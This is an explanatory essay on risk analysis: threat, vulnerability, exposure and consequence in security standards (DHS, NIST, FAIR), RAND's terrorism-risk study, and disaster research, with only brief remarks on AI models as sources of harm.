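# Risk as the Concurrence of Threats and Vulnerabilities, and Its Use in Analysing Catastrophic Risk from AI

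## What risk, threat and vulnerability mean

In risk analysis, a threat is a source of possible harm, and a vulnerability is a property of the thing at risk, or of its surroundings, that lets the harm happen. Many people who study risk hold that harm needs both at once. A burglary, for example, needs both a thief and a way into the house. Security officers, flood planners and philosophers all use some version of this idea, but they define the two words differently. An analyst's definitions affect what they look for and what a government then tries to fix.

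Most of the definitions come from four traditions: security analysis, disaster research, general risk theory and the study of existential risk. Analysts disagree about whether a vulnerability is a flaw or any condition without which the harm could not occur, and about whether advanced AI is a threat or a vulnerability. They also disagree about whether anyone can estimate threat and vulnerability separately and multiply them, and about which of the two to reduce.

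### A burglar and an unlocked door

A family goes out for the evening and leaves the back door unlocked while a burglar is active on their street. The contents of the house are the asset, meaning whatever is at risk and has value, which can be anything from a laptop to a civilisation. The second edition of the US Department of Homeland Security's official glossary of risk terms (DHS, 2010) also counts people, structures, information and processes as assets.

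The burglar is the threat. In the narrow security sense, a threat is an actor with both the intent and the capability to do harm. DHS uses "adversary" for someone who may have only the intent, so a man in prison who dreams of robbing the house is an adversary but not a threat. A storm or a burst pipe could ruin the same laptop, but a source of harm that has no intent is usually called a hazard. DHS distinguishes a threat from a hazard by whether it is directed at something. Usage is looser in practice, and DHS's own definition of "threat" also includes natural occurrences.

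The unlocked door is the vulnerability. DHS defines a vulnerability as a "physical feature or operational attribute" that leaves an asset open to exploitation or susceptible to a hazard. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines it more broadly in *Vulnerability* (2017), as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person or community more susceptible to hazards. By that definition, the vulnerability might include the family's inability to afford a better lock. Under either definition, a vulnerability can exist for years without causing harm. The information security office at Washington University in St. Louis gives the example of a car left unlocked in a public car park, which gives a thief an opening but does not mean that harm will occur.

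An asset is exposed when it lies within a hazard's reach. The house is exposed because it stands on the burglar's street. Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) distinguish exposure from vulnerability in *Determinants of Risk*, a chapter for the UN's climate panel, because people can be exposed without being vulnerable. A household on a floodplain is exposed to floods, but it may not be vulnerable if it has enough money to alter the building and its own habits. Exposure alone can determine whether a hazard causes a disaster or no harm. PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on a UN disaster-reduction site, compares two Category 5 typhoons that crossed the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at about 240 kilometres per hour, but it harmed nobody because nobody was in its path. Haiyan's peaked at 315, and the storm affected 11 million people, caused more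 than 6,000 casualties and cost over $1.5 billion. Haiyan was the stronger storm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure, but even a storm that strong would have harmed nobody on Lekima's path.

The last component of risk is the consequence, which is the kind and amount of harm that follows if the threat succeeds. DHS lists human, economic, psychological and "mission" consequences (damage to an organisation's ability to do its job). For the family, these might be the price of the laptop and some weeks of bad sleep. DHS defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by the outcome's likelihood and consequences.

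### The concurrence claim

The concurrence claim is that there is no risk unless a threat and a matching vulnerability are present together. Criminologists have a version of this claim in routine activity theory, which says that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a guardian who could stop it. The textbook chapter *Environmental Criminology* quotes Andresen's 2010 statement that these three must converge in time and space for a crime to occur. For example, a burglar who comes on Tuesday can't use a door that was open only on Monday.

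A threat and a vulnerability must match as well as occur together. An unlocked door makes a house vulnerable to burglary, but not to a burst pipe. Similarly, Cardona and colleagues point out that a population can be vulnerable to hurricanes but not to landslides, and they object to calling children or the elderly "vulnerable" without naming the danger. They are less clear about when vulnerability begins. They write that people must be exposed to an event to be vulnerable to it, but also that a hazard arriving in a new area reveals weaknesses that were already there. The second statement fits the burglary example better, because the door was unlocked before anyone tried to open it.

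The claim also applies to one route to harm at a time. DHS gives an example in which a system can be damaged in two ways. In the first, someone attempts an attack (probability 0.05), the guards fail to stop it (0.1) and the security equipment also fails (0.3), which gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015. In the second, a natural disaster strikes, with probability 0.2. The chance of damage by at least one route is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or about 0.2012. Removing every attacker would lower this only to 0.2. That is consistent with the concurrence claim, because the attack route would be closed, but an analyst who had listed only attackers would have missed nearly all of the danger. The disaster route has no vulnerability term, because DHS assumes that any disaster would cause the damage. A fuller analysis would include the chance that the system withstands it.

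### Necessity, proportionality and independence

People who accept the concurrence claim often accept two further claims without noticing. Below, T stands for the size of the threat, V for the size of the vulnerability and R for the risk.

- Necessity: remove either factor and the risk is zero. If T = 0 or V = 0, then R = 0. This is the concurrence claim in symbols.
- Proportionality: halve either factor, with the other held fixed, and the risk halves.
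- Independence: an action that changes one factor leaves the other as it was.

Official definitions differ, sometimes within a single page, in which of these claims they imply. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, first calls risk a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Taken literally, that implies none of the three claims, since a function can have any shape. The page then offers the product of the three factors as a widely used approach, which implies necessity and proportionality. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* likewise multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Neither formula implies independence, because a product gives the risk for any set of values but doesn't show whether somebody can change one value without changing the others.

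Suppose that the probability of someone attacking a building in any year is 0.1, that an attack has a 0.5 probability of succeeding, and that a successful attack would kill 200 people. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 a year. This is a long-run average. About one year in twenty would have 200 deaths, and the others would have none.

| Case | Chance of attack in a year | Chance of success if attacked | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
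|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 |
| Threat halved | 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 | 5 |
| Vulnerability halved | 0.1 | 0.25 | 200 | 5 |
| Consequence halved | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| No threat | 0 | 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| No vulnerability | 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Attack certain | 1 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Success certain | 0.1 | 1 | 200 | 20 |

Halving any one factor would save five lives a year, and reducing the threat or the vulnerability to zero would save all ten. But the factors differ in how much they can increase the risk. The vulnerability is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so in this example it can at most double the risk, while a rise in the threat could multiply it by ten.

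Proportionality holds in the table because the example measures vulnerability as the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens. Multiplying this by the probability that an attack happens gives the probability of a successful attack, and DHS describes this split as the typical way to break down that likelihood. If vulnerability is measured differently, proportionality can fail while necessity still holds. For example, if vulnerability is measured by counting unlocked doors, a house with two has twice the vulnerability of a house with one. But locking one of the two doors doesn't stop a burglar who tries both, while locking both reduces the risk of a walk-in theft to zero.

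The error can also run in the opposite direction, because halving a weakness can cut the risk by more than half. Suppose an attacker has to pass two checkpoints, each of which misses half of all attackers, and the misses are independent. The chance of getting through is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so with the same attack probability and the same 200 deaths, the expected toll is 5 a year. Halving the miss rate at both checkpoints lowers the chance of getting through to 0.0625 and the expected toll to 1.25 a year, a quarter of what it was.

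Independence fails because people react. Suppose the building's owners put up barriers that cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25. The table gives 5 expected deaths. But if the barriers are visible, they may also deter some attackers, and if half give up, expected deaths fall to 0.05 × 0.25 × 200 = 2.5. Attackers may instead adapt by waiting, bringing more resources, changing their method or picking another target, which DHS calls "threat shifting". If more resources raise their chance of success back to 0.4, expected deaths are 8. If they turn instead to an unprotected building next door, with the old 0.5 chance of success and 300 people inside, expected deaths across the two buildings are 15, which is more than before the barriers went up. According to the DHS glossary, shifting is frequently but not always frictionless for the adversary, and a defence still has some value if it makes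 attackers lose time or use up extra resources.

The reaction need not come from an enemy. Cardona and colleagues give the case of dikes, which protect the land behind them at once but also encourage people to settle there, so that the risk may be higher in the long term. In all of these cases the multiplication is correct once the new numbers are in. The mistake is to change one number and assume that the others will stay put. Necessity is untouched throughout, since a building that no attack can harm is safe from attack however its enemies react. (Statisticians use "independent" in another sense, for two events neither of which alters the probability of the other. Independence here concerns what happens when somebody intervenes.)

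### Catastrophic and existential risk

An expected toll of ten deaths a year can describe the risk of an attack on one building or a yearly chance of one in 800 million of killing all eight billion people alive. A risk is catastrophic when the possible harm is very large, such as millions of deaths or the breakdown of social order. It is existential when the possible harm is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the difference is whether humanity could recover, as survivors could after a plague that killed a hundred million people. Disaster researchers use the related idea of systemic risk, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes as risk that spreads across connected systems and can lead to the collapse of entire systems and threaten society as a whole.

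Definitions that work for a server may fit badly when applied to humanity as a whole. A server has an owner and a boundary, and may have a backup. Its attackers mostly come from outside, the owner can patch the hole they used, and past break-ins give some idea of how often to expect more. Humanity has no backup, and because it has never gone extinct, it has no past cases from which to work out a yearly rate. Many of the possible sources of harm are already inside it. Some of its weaknesses, such as people's need for food and air, are not what an engineer would call a hole and cannot be patched.

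Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. A company that defends its AI model against hackers is practising security, and the model is the asset. If the concern is harm the model might do to people outside the company, those people are the asset and the model is the source of harm. An audit that found no vulnerabilities in the company's servers would not reduce that danger. Khlaaf concludes that safety methods may suit harms from AI models better than threat modelling, the security practice of working out how outsiders could attack a system.

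Cardona and colleagues report with high confidence that in rare, intense events, the strength of the event and people's exposure to it account for more of the loss than vulnerability does, while vulnerability matters increasingly in milder and more frequent events. According to PreventionWeb, everyone in the path of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 was at risk, whatever their income or social class. This is consistent with the claim that risk requires both a threat and a vulnerability, because the people on the shore were all vulnerable, but so nearly equally that vulnerability did not explain who was hurt and who was not. PreventionWeb concludes that only timely evacuation could have saved lives, which would not be possible with a hazard that reached the whole planet.

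## How security analysts define threat and vulnerability

Everyone on the shore was vulnerable to the 2004 tsunami, so a list of weaknesses would not have helped a planner predict who would be hurt. Security analysts usually have a different problem, because almost every building and computer system has more weaknesses than its owner can afford to fix. Most of these weaknesses never lead to harm, so the owner needs to know which ones somebody is likely to use.

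Security analysts treat harm as the result of someone or something exploiting a weakness. An analyst lists threats and weaknesses, then works out which threats could exploit which weaknesses. Much of the value of this method is that the analyst can ignore any threat or weakness without a match. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for internet engineers, calls a threat to a system with no corresponding vulnerability a "dangling threat", and a vulnerability with no corresponding threat a "dangling vulnerability". In either case there is "no implied risk", so under these definitions risk requires the concurrence of a threat and a vulnerability. For example, some attackers break into databases by typing commands into a web form, a method known as SQL injection. An organisation that has no database can ignore these attackers, however many there are.

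According to Shirey, an owner can eliminate a risk either by countering the threat or by removing the vulnerability. Failing that, the owner can insure against the loss, limit it, or accept it. Accepting it is often reasonable, since a weakness may be tolerable if it is very hard to exploit or if an attacker would gain little from it. But if the attack is easy and well understood, and many people use the system, somebody will probably have enough reason to try. A flaw that is urgent in a bank's software can therefore be trivial in a hobbyist's.

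### Definitions in information security

Information security specialists agree fairly closely on what a vulnerability is, but not on what counts as a threat. The narrowest definition is in TaoSecurity's blog post *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), where a threat is somebody both able and willing to exploit a weakness, such as an intruder who uses a hole in Microsoft's web server software to take control of the machine. The post criticises a US trade magazine for mostly printing "threat" where it should have printed "vulnerability". The mistake matters because a company can patch its own software but can seldom do much about the intruder.

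Other definitions of threat also cover accidents. *Internet Security Glossary* (Shirey, 2000) defines a threat as a circumstance, capability, action or event that could breach security and cause harm. That includes earthquakes and failing computers as well as criminals. Shirey recorded the narrower sense, a hostile entity's capability plus its intent, as US government usage. The 2007 edition added "entity" to the list, so a burglar now counts as a threat, as well as what he might do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) also defines a threat broadly, as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for a family of international standards on information security, defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident.

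| Source | What a threat is | Are accidents threats? | What a vulnerability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaoSecurity | A party with capability and intention | No | A weakness in an asset that could lead to exploitation |
| Shirey, 2007 edition | An entity, circumstance, capability, action or event that could cause harm | Yes | A flaw or weakness in design, implementation, or operation and management |
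| NIST | A circumstance or event that could cause harm | Yes | A weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or their implementation |
| ISO/IEC 27000 | A potential cause of an unwanted incident | Yes | A weakness of an asset or control |

All four describe a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat could exploit. ISO/IEC 27000 also mentions controls, meaning defences, because these can be weak too, as when a guard falls asleep. Shirey sorts weaknesses by whether they arise in a system's design, its implementation, or its operation and management, and other entries in the same glossary give examples. WEP, an early method of encrypting wireless networks, had several design flaws that would have made even a perfect implementation insecure, and it was often badly implemented and managed as well. A weakness in operation can be as simple as a factory-set password that nobody has changed.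 These differences affect how hard a weakness is to fix, since an owner can change a password in a minute, whereas a flawed design has to be replaced everywhere it is in use.

Shirey's definition of a vulnerability also requires that someone could exploit the weakness to violate the system's security policy, which is a set of rules about who may do what. Whether an open file is a vulnerability therefore depends on whether the owner meant it to be open, which an analyst cannot determine by inspecting the computer.

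### From threat source to impact

NIST wrote its guide for US federal agencies, replacing a 2002 edition, but also encourages companies and state governments to use it. The guide describes risk as a chain in which a threat source starts a threat event, which exploits one or more vulnerabilities, causing an adverse impact.

Suppose a hospital is worried about losing access to its patient records. The threat source might be a gang that locks files and demands money to release them. NIST describes a hostile source by its capability, intent and targeting. Targeting here means whether the gang is after this hospital or anyone who opens the wrong email. The threat event is the attack, in which the gang sends staff an infected attachment, gets into the network and encrypts the records.

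The hospital runs an outdated mail program and keeps its backups on the same network as the originals. NIST considers it more useful to analyse such weaknesses together than one at a time, because an attacker may be able to reach some of them only after exploiting others. The gang can't reach the backups until it has got in through the mail program. NIST also has analysts look for "predisposing conditions", which make harm more or less likely once an event has begun. For example, a building's location on a flood plain makes harm more likely, while a computer's lack of any network connection makes it less likely. The hospital can't disconnect its computers because it has to exchange records with other clinics.

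The hospital then estimates likelihood in three steps.

1. How likely is it that the event begins within a stated period, such as the next year? For a hostile source, the estimate typically rests on intent, capability and targeting. For an accident it rests on past records or other data.
2. If the event begins, how likely is it to cause harm of any size?
3. What is the overall likelihood, given both answers?

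If the hospital's answers are 0.3 and 0.5 and it multiplies them, the overall likelihood is 0.15. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the factors, and does not require multiplication or even numbers. Risk is a function of this overall likelihood and of impact, which is the amount of harm to anyone with a stake in the hospital, including its patients and the clinics that depend on it. NIST cautions that such assessments are often imprecise, and the 0.15 is only as accurate as the hospital's two guesses.

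Different sources can cause the same event. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline because of a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. An analyst who starts from attackers would find the first two causes. One who starts from the server, and from what would happen if it stopped, is more likely to find all five and to notice that a spare server would help with most of them. NIST allows an assessment to start from threats, from vulnerabilities, or from assets and impacts.

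NIST also warns against matching threats and vulnerabilities one to one. This may be undesirable for a whole line of work, and is often a problem even for a single computer system, because there are so many of each and one event can exploit several weaknesses. NIST suggests using threat scenarios instead, which are sequences of events attributed to a source. The security view is stronger in this form because it still requires a weakness for every harm, but the analyst no longer has to pair every threat with every vulnerability.

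### Vulnerability as a contest

The security specialist Jack Jones devised a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) in the 2000s, and The Open Group, an industry consortium, now publishes it as a standard. FAIR analysts define vulnerability as the chance that an attempt succeeds (formally, the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event), rather than as a hole or a flaw.

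Analysts estimate vulnerability, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, by comparing two quantities on one scale. Threat capability is the attacker's skill and resources, expressed as a percentile of all attackers. Resistance strength is the percentage of those attackers that the defence could stop. An attempt succeeds when capability exceeds strength. For example, a defence with a strength of 80 stops the weakest 80% of attackers. If the people who attack are a random sample of all attackers, the vulnerability is 20%. If the company has something that attracts only the more skilled half, spread evenly from 50 to 100, those above 80 succeed. They make up 20 of the 50 points, so the vulnerability is 40%. If only the weaker half attack, the vulnerability is zero.

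Analysts then multiply these quantities to get the expected loss. With six attempts a year and a vulnerability of 40%, the expected number of losses is 2.4 a year. At $50,000 each, the expected loss is $120,000 a year. In practice nobody knows the strength of a defence exactly, so analysts give a range for each quantity. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of values for the threat's capability and the defence's strength, and counts how often capability exceeds strength.

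Under this definition, a company's vulnerability can change even when its defences don't. The defences were the same in all three cases, but vulnerability went from zero to 40% because the attackers changed. Similarly, if burglars learn to pick locks, a FAIR analyst will record a rise in the vulnerability of every house on the street, including those whose doors and locks are unchanged. An analyst who regards vulnerability as a property of the house would say that the threat had grown. Both descriptions are correct, but an analyst who combined figures from the two approaches could easily count the burglars' new skill twice or not at all.

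### Terrorism risk as a product

After the attacks of September 2001, US officials had to decide how much to spend on protecting each city, but they disagreed about what risk meant. Willis, Morral and colleagues described three views in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a study for RAND, a US research organisation. Some thought a city was at high risk if terrorists were known to prefer it as a target. Others looked for vulnerable sites, such as a nuclear plant, whether or not anyone had threatened them. Still others looked at consequences, and considered a chemical store near a town centre a greater risk than a similar one farther away.

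RAND combined the three by giving each a measure. A threat, as in the narrow security sense, requires both intent and capability. RAND measured threat as the probability that a specific target suffers a specific kind of attack in a specific period, such as the yearly probability of a radiological attack on a city's football stadium. Intelligence agencies more often think of threats as groups of people, because they want to find and stop them. RAND chose attacks and targets because someone dividing up a budget cares more about what is in danger than about who might attack it.

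Vulnerability is the probability that an attack does damage, given that it happens. A hotel and a fortified military base might be equally likely to face a car bomb, but the bomb is more likely to do serious damage at the hotel. Consequence is the expected amount of damage, given an attack that does some. RAND measures deaths, injuries and property damage separately, so one building can have three vulnerabilities to the same bomb. Write A for "an attack occurs", S for "the attack does damage" and D for the amount of damage in a year. The vertical bar means "given". Then

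E(D) = P(A) × P(S | A) × E(D | A and S)

or Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, the TVC formula. The result is an expected yearly loss, like the ten deaths a year in the earlier example of the building.

On this reading, the multiplication follows from the rules of probability for any one target, kind of attack and kind of damage, because the damage is zero unless an attack occurs and succeeds. The equation holds even if terrorists pick weak targets on purpose, provided that each number is correct for the attacks that would actually take place. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has argued that this condition is very hard to meet. RAND acknowledged that the three factors depend on one another because terrorists act strategically, but did not model the dependence. Adding up risks across targets is also difficult, since a nuclear attack on a city would change the expected damage at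 every other target within the blast.

The measures do have a practical advantage, because each factor corresponds to a type of policy. Intelligence work and military action against terrorists reduce the threat, surveillance and stronger buildings reduce the vulnerability, and emergency services and compensation reduce the consequences. The factors also call for different experts, whom RAND did not consider equally reliable. Engineers can study how a building responds to a bomb, and existing models of explosions and chemical releases help estimate consequences. But threat estimates depend on what terrorists want and can do, and specialists frequently disagree about that. RAND considered these estimates probably the greatest source of uncertainty.

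The *DHS Risk Lexicon*, a 2010 glossary, splits the likelihood of a deliberate attack into threat and vulnerability in the same way. For other hazards, threat is the likelihood that the hazard occurs. But the glossary's main definition of vulnerability describes a feature of the asset, so the word can mean either an unlocked door or the chance that a burglar gets through it, and readers of a DHS assessment have to work out which is meant. RAND had also recommended that DHS consistently define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. The glossary defines risk more loosely, in a way that would fit a rating of "high" as well as a number.

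### A test on American cities

In fiscal year 2004 the Urban Areas Security Initiative, a DHS grant programme, gave $675 million to 50 urban areas that DHS believed to be at highest risk. DHS kept the details of its formula private, but it reportedly gave population a weight of nine, infrastructure six and information about threats three. RAND examined how well various ways of estimating risk would have divided the money. It merged three pairs of neighbouring areas, such as Minneapolis and St. Paul, which left 47.

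The simplest estimate of an area's risk was its share of the total population. Another was density-weighted population, which is population multiplied by people per square mile. The reasoning was that population is related to the consequences of an attack and density to the threat, since terrorists who want to kill many people would prefer to attack where people are close together. The most elaborate estimate came from an event-based model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS) had built for insurers. RMS took 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a small nuclear weapon, and calculated the damage each would do at particular targets. Experts supplied three versions of the likelihoods, which gave New York 304 expected deaths a year in the standard version, 401 in a more pessimistic one and 221 in a more optimistic one. RAND merged the three versions into a single set of shares, chosen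 to underestimate any city's risk as little as possible.

| Urban area | Share of actual grants | Share of population | Share of density-weighted population | Share in event-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 7% | 8% | 38% | 67% |
| Chicago | 5% | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Los Angeles–Long Beach | 6% | 8% | 11% | 4% |
| Las Vegas | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.03% | less than 0.001% |

The actual grants followed population closely. Under the event-based estimate, 32 of the 47 areas would together have received less than $70,000. The tiny shares at the bottom are not a reliable ranking, though. Pittsburgh came last, below Baton Rouge, although the standard RMS figures gave Pittsburgh several hundred times as many expected deaths. RAND's method penalised large underestimates far more than small ones, so putting the small cities in the wrong order added little to the penalty.

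Nobody can observe a city's true risk of terrorism, so RAND simulated it. One set of simulations started from the RMS figures and multiplied or divided each city's figure by a random factor of up to 100. New York's 304 expected deaths could become anything from about 3 to 30,400. RAND ran 5,000 trials at each of seven levels of error. In each trial, it compared the simulated shares of risk with the estimated ones and added up the squares of the underestimates. As a baseline, it also tested an estimate that assigned shares at random.

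The event-based estimate had the smallest errors, both on average and in the worst case. The errors from density-weighted population were closer to those of the event-based estimate than to those of plain population, which was not much better than the random shares. The event-based estimate's advantage was partly built in, because RAND had derived it from the same RMS figures that it used to simulate the true risk. RAND therefore ran a second set of simulations in which the true risk varied around density-weighted population instead. Density-weighted population then did best when the errors were small, and the event-based estimate was about as good on average when they were large. Plain population again did little better than the random shares.

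RAND took the results as a reason to prefer density-weighted population to plain population until DHS had a reliable event-based model. The test partly supports that advice, but less than the number of trials might suggest. Both versions of the truth put a large part of the country's risk in New York, so any estimate that spread the risk more evenly was bound to do badly. Plain population might have done well if the real risk were spread more evenly, for instance because terrorists preferred unguarded places. RAND called for a further test with an independent event-based model. The scoring did not use past attacks, so the test shows which estimates still do well when RMS or the density figures are somewhat wrong, but not whether either is right.

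Density-weighted population, which takes one multiplication of census figures, did almost as well as thousands of estimates of attacks and damage. This casts some doubt on the value of the TVC formula. But the density-weighted figure stays the same if a city surrounds its stadium with barriers or the police break up a terrorist cell. Only a model with separate entries for threat, vulnerability and consequence can show what such measures achieve. RAND therefore recommended the density-weighted figure for slow decisions, such as where to train emergency workers over many years, and event-based models for choosing defences and responding to new intelligence. Neither method shows where money would do the most good. New York could have a far higher risk than Des Moines, but a dollar might still prevent more harm in Des Moines if cheap improvements remained to be made there.

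RAND also found that the order of the estimates hardly changed when it used the optimistic version of the RMS figures, in which terrorists never use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It asked whether risk might be a fairly stable characteristic of a region's infrastructure or population, whatever the threat. If so, planners could learn much of what they need by studying cities rather than terrorists. Results from one insurers' model are not enough to establish this, and RAND noted that the finding depended on the model and its settings.

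### What the security view takes for granted

The security view works best when a defender must match limited defences to particular attackers. It explains why a hotel and an army base need different protection from the same car bomb, and why a company can fix one flaw immediately and leave a hundred others alone. But it depends on conditions that hold for most office networks and not for many other things.

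Someone must be able to specify the asset and what counts as harm to it. A hospital can do this for its records by writing a security policy. This is harder for a city, because its residents disagree about whether deaths or economic losses matter more. RAND treated that question as a value judgement for the public and policymakers, then compared the cities' shares mainly by expected deaths.

The view is also easiest to apply when the attacker is an outsider. RAND describes threats as external forces that act on a target, and vulnerabilities as properties of the target itself. A malicious administrator does not fit this division well, because the administrator is part of the hospital's staff and uses access that the job requires. The hospital can't remove the weakness without removing the job. Security analysts have ways of handling insiders, such as requiring two people to approve a sensitive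 action. The division is even harder to apply to an AI system that a company builds and runs itself.

Finally, an analyst needs reasonably complete lists of threats and vulnerabilities. The 37 kinds of attack in the RMS model left out suicide bombers on foot and attacks on liquefied gas tankers, though people commonly discussed both at the time. Vulnerabilities are also hard to list, because NIST expects new ones to emerge as technology and the organisation's work change. A vulnerability that seems to be "dangling" may have an attacker nobody has noticed yet. According to Shirey, the US Department of Defense has sometimes avoided the problem with data confidentiality policies that prescribe controls without listing the threats, partly because such a list would be dangerous if attackers obtained it.

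NIST counts dependence on a particular energy source or supplier as a possible vulnerability, even though it is not a flaw in the ordinary sense. A hospital, for example, needs electricity, and no patch will remove that need. In such cases, NIST suggests that the most effective step may be to redesign the work so that staff can carry on when the computers fail.

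## How disaster researchers define hazard and vulnerability

Disaster researchers would ordinarily count a hospital's need for electricity as a vulnerability. Security analysts find it harder to classify because they mostly look for weaknesses that somebody could exploit. Floods and earthquakes are not deliberate attacks, and a family's chance of surviving them often depends more on its income, or on where it can afford to live, than on any flaw an inspector could find and repair.

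### Why disasters are not simply natural

Disaster researchers call an earthquake or a storm a hazard. Whether it becomes a disaster depends on the condition of the society it strikes. After an earthquake and tsunami hit Lisbon in 1755, Jean-Jacques Rousseau suggested in a letter to Voltaire that the city's crowding had added to the toll. The modern version of this idea dates from 1976, when Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters* in *Nature*. They argued that disasters had become more common over several decades, although nobody had shown that the earth or the climate had become more violent. If the hazards were much the same, people must have become more vulnerable to them.

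Kelman and Golding argue more briefly, in *Unnatural hazards*, that vulnerability determines whether a hazard ends in disaster. This is slightly oversimplified, because the two typhoons of 2013 differed mainly in that only one had people in its path. The argument is stronger when rich and poor people live with the same hazard. In *At Risk*, a book on the social causes of disasters, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues (2003) compare hillside homes in California with those in Rio de Janeiro and Caracas. Heavy rain can wash away either. But wealthy Californians can pay for engineering that makes landslides rarer, and some of them chose the slope for its view, whereas slum dwellers live there because it is the closest affordable housing to their work. After a landslide, the Californians usually have insurance and jobs to go back to. The slum dwellers may have lost their homes, tools and places of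 business in one night.

Famine is the strongest case for considering vulnerability as well as hazard. Drought ruins a harvest, but whether people starve also depends on who can still buy food and on what the government does. Wisner and colleagues estimate that famine and drought caused about 87% of all deaths from natural hazards between 1900 and 1999. They raised the official figures because governments often conceal famines. China's government denied the famine of 1958–1961 for more than twenty years, and estimates of its deaths range from 13 million to 30 million or more.

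The argument from trends has held up less well than these comparisons. Wisner and colleagues repeated it in 2003 in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an excerpt from *At Risk*. They reported a general consensus that hazard events had not become more numerous, and judged that disasters had increased too fast for better reporting alone to explain. Janos Bogardi, in the foreword to Juan Carlos Villagrán de León's *Vulnerability* (2006), a review for the United Nations University, agreed about earthquakes and volcanoes but wrote that storms, floods and similar events seemed to be becoming more frequent and stronger. Extreme events had become two or three times as frequent over thirty years, while economic losses had grown sixfold. Something besides the hazards was therefore raising the losses, but the reason may have been that more wealth was exposed, rather than that people had become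 less able to protect it.

### The pressure-and-release model

Wisner and colleagues define vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their situation that affect their capacity to "anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from" a natural hazard. Because the definition includes recovery, a street trader who escapes a flood unhurt but loses her stock and savings was still highly vulnerable to it, and is now more vulnerable to the next one. Wisner and colleagues use the word only for people, and call buildings "unsafe" and slopes "hazardous". They would call a family vulnerable if it can't afford anything better than a flimsy house, whereas a security analyst would say that the house itself has a vulnerability.

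The pressure-and-release model is meant to explain why the family can't afford one. In the model, a disaster happens when people are caught between two pressures, the hazard and their own unsafe conditions. Researchers trace the unsafe conditions back through "dynamic pressures" to "root causes". The earthquake that killed about 23,000 people in Guatemala in February 1976 illustrates this chain of causes.

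1. Root causes are long-standing arrangements of power and wealth. Guatemala had a long history of political violence and injustice, and its Mayan majority had little land and less influence.
2. Dynamic pressures are processes that turn root causes into danger in a particular place. Wisner and colleagues discuss seven, which are population change, urbanisation, war, global economic pressures such as foreign debt, the degradation of natural resources, global environmental change and harmful trends in farming. In Guatemala, the capital was growing quickly, and poor newcomers settled in its ravines.
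3. Unsafe conditions are the specific circumstances in which the hazard finds people. Poor Guatemalans lived in flimsier houses than the rich, and on steeper slopes.

Slum dwellers and Mayans in poor towns and hamlets died at the highest rates in the earthquake. Middle-class homes were sturdier and on safer sites, and their owners recovered more easily. A journalist called the earthquake a "class-quake". The years of civil war that followed added further causes of vulnerability, as soldiers forced hundreds of thousands of Mayans into new settlements and others fled to the mountains, often to dangerous ground.

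"Release" means relieving the pressure by reducing vulnerability, since nobody can stop an earthquake. A government could enforce building codes, which would change the unsafe conditions, or act further back in the causal chain by redistributing land. Wisner and colleagues think that governments prefer technical measures against the hazard because social measures to reduce vulnerability usually mean changing who holds power.

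The evidence is weaker for causes further back in the chain. An engineer can test whether an adobe wall will fall in an earthquake, but nobody can test how Guatemala would have fared with a different distribution of land. Wisner and colleagues acknowledge a serious lack of analysis of how global processes produce vulnerability. They also object to equating vulnerability with poverty, because a correlation between the two does not explain how a poor person comes to be in danger from a particular hazard. One study they cite found many young, low-income immigrant single mothers living beside San Pedro harbour in Los Angeles, near refineries and on soil that shakes badly in an earthquake, while other women lived two miles away in mansions above the ocean. A checklist that listed "women" as a vulnerable group would have missed these differences in income, immigration status, family situation and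 location.

Where a cause sits in the chain also depends on when the disaster happens. In 1521 the Spanish decided to build Mexico City on the bed of a lake they had drained. Wisner and colleagues count that decision as a root cause of modern vulnerability, and recent urban growth as a dynamic pressure. The decision also worsened the hazard, since soft lake sediment amplifies earthquake shaking. After the earthquake of 1985, many working-class residents refused to leave the dangerous area for the outskirts because they would have been far from their work.

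Some disasters hardly fit the model. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in their sleep, rich and poor alike. The concurrence claim still holds here, because the villagers needed air and lived within reach of the gas, but inequality among them does not help explain who died. Wisner and colleagues regard such events as rare. They also treat the Black Death and the influenza of 1918–1919 as limits of their approach, since both apparently killed with little distinction between social groups. Anyone who applies the model to human extinction faces the same limit.

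### Hazard multiplied by vulnerability

Two UN bodies, the disaster relief office UNDRO and UNESCO, brought experts together in July 1979 to agree on common definitions. As Cardona, Hurtado and colleagues (2003), in *The Notion of Disaster Risk*, recount, the experts defined hazard (H) as the probability that a damaging natural event occurs in a given area and period. Vulnerability (V) was the degree of loss from an event of a given size, on a scale from 0 for no damage to 1 for total loss. The "elements at risk" (E) were the people, buildings and activities in the area. Risk, the expected loss, was then

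R = E × H × V

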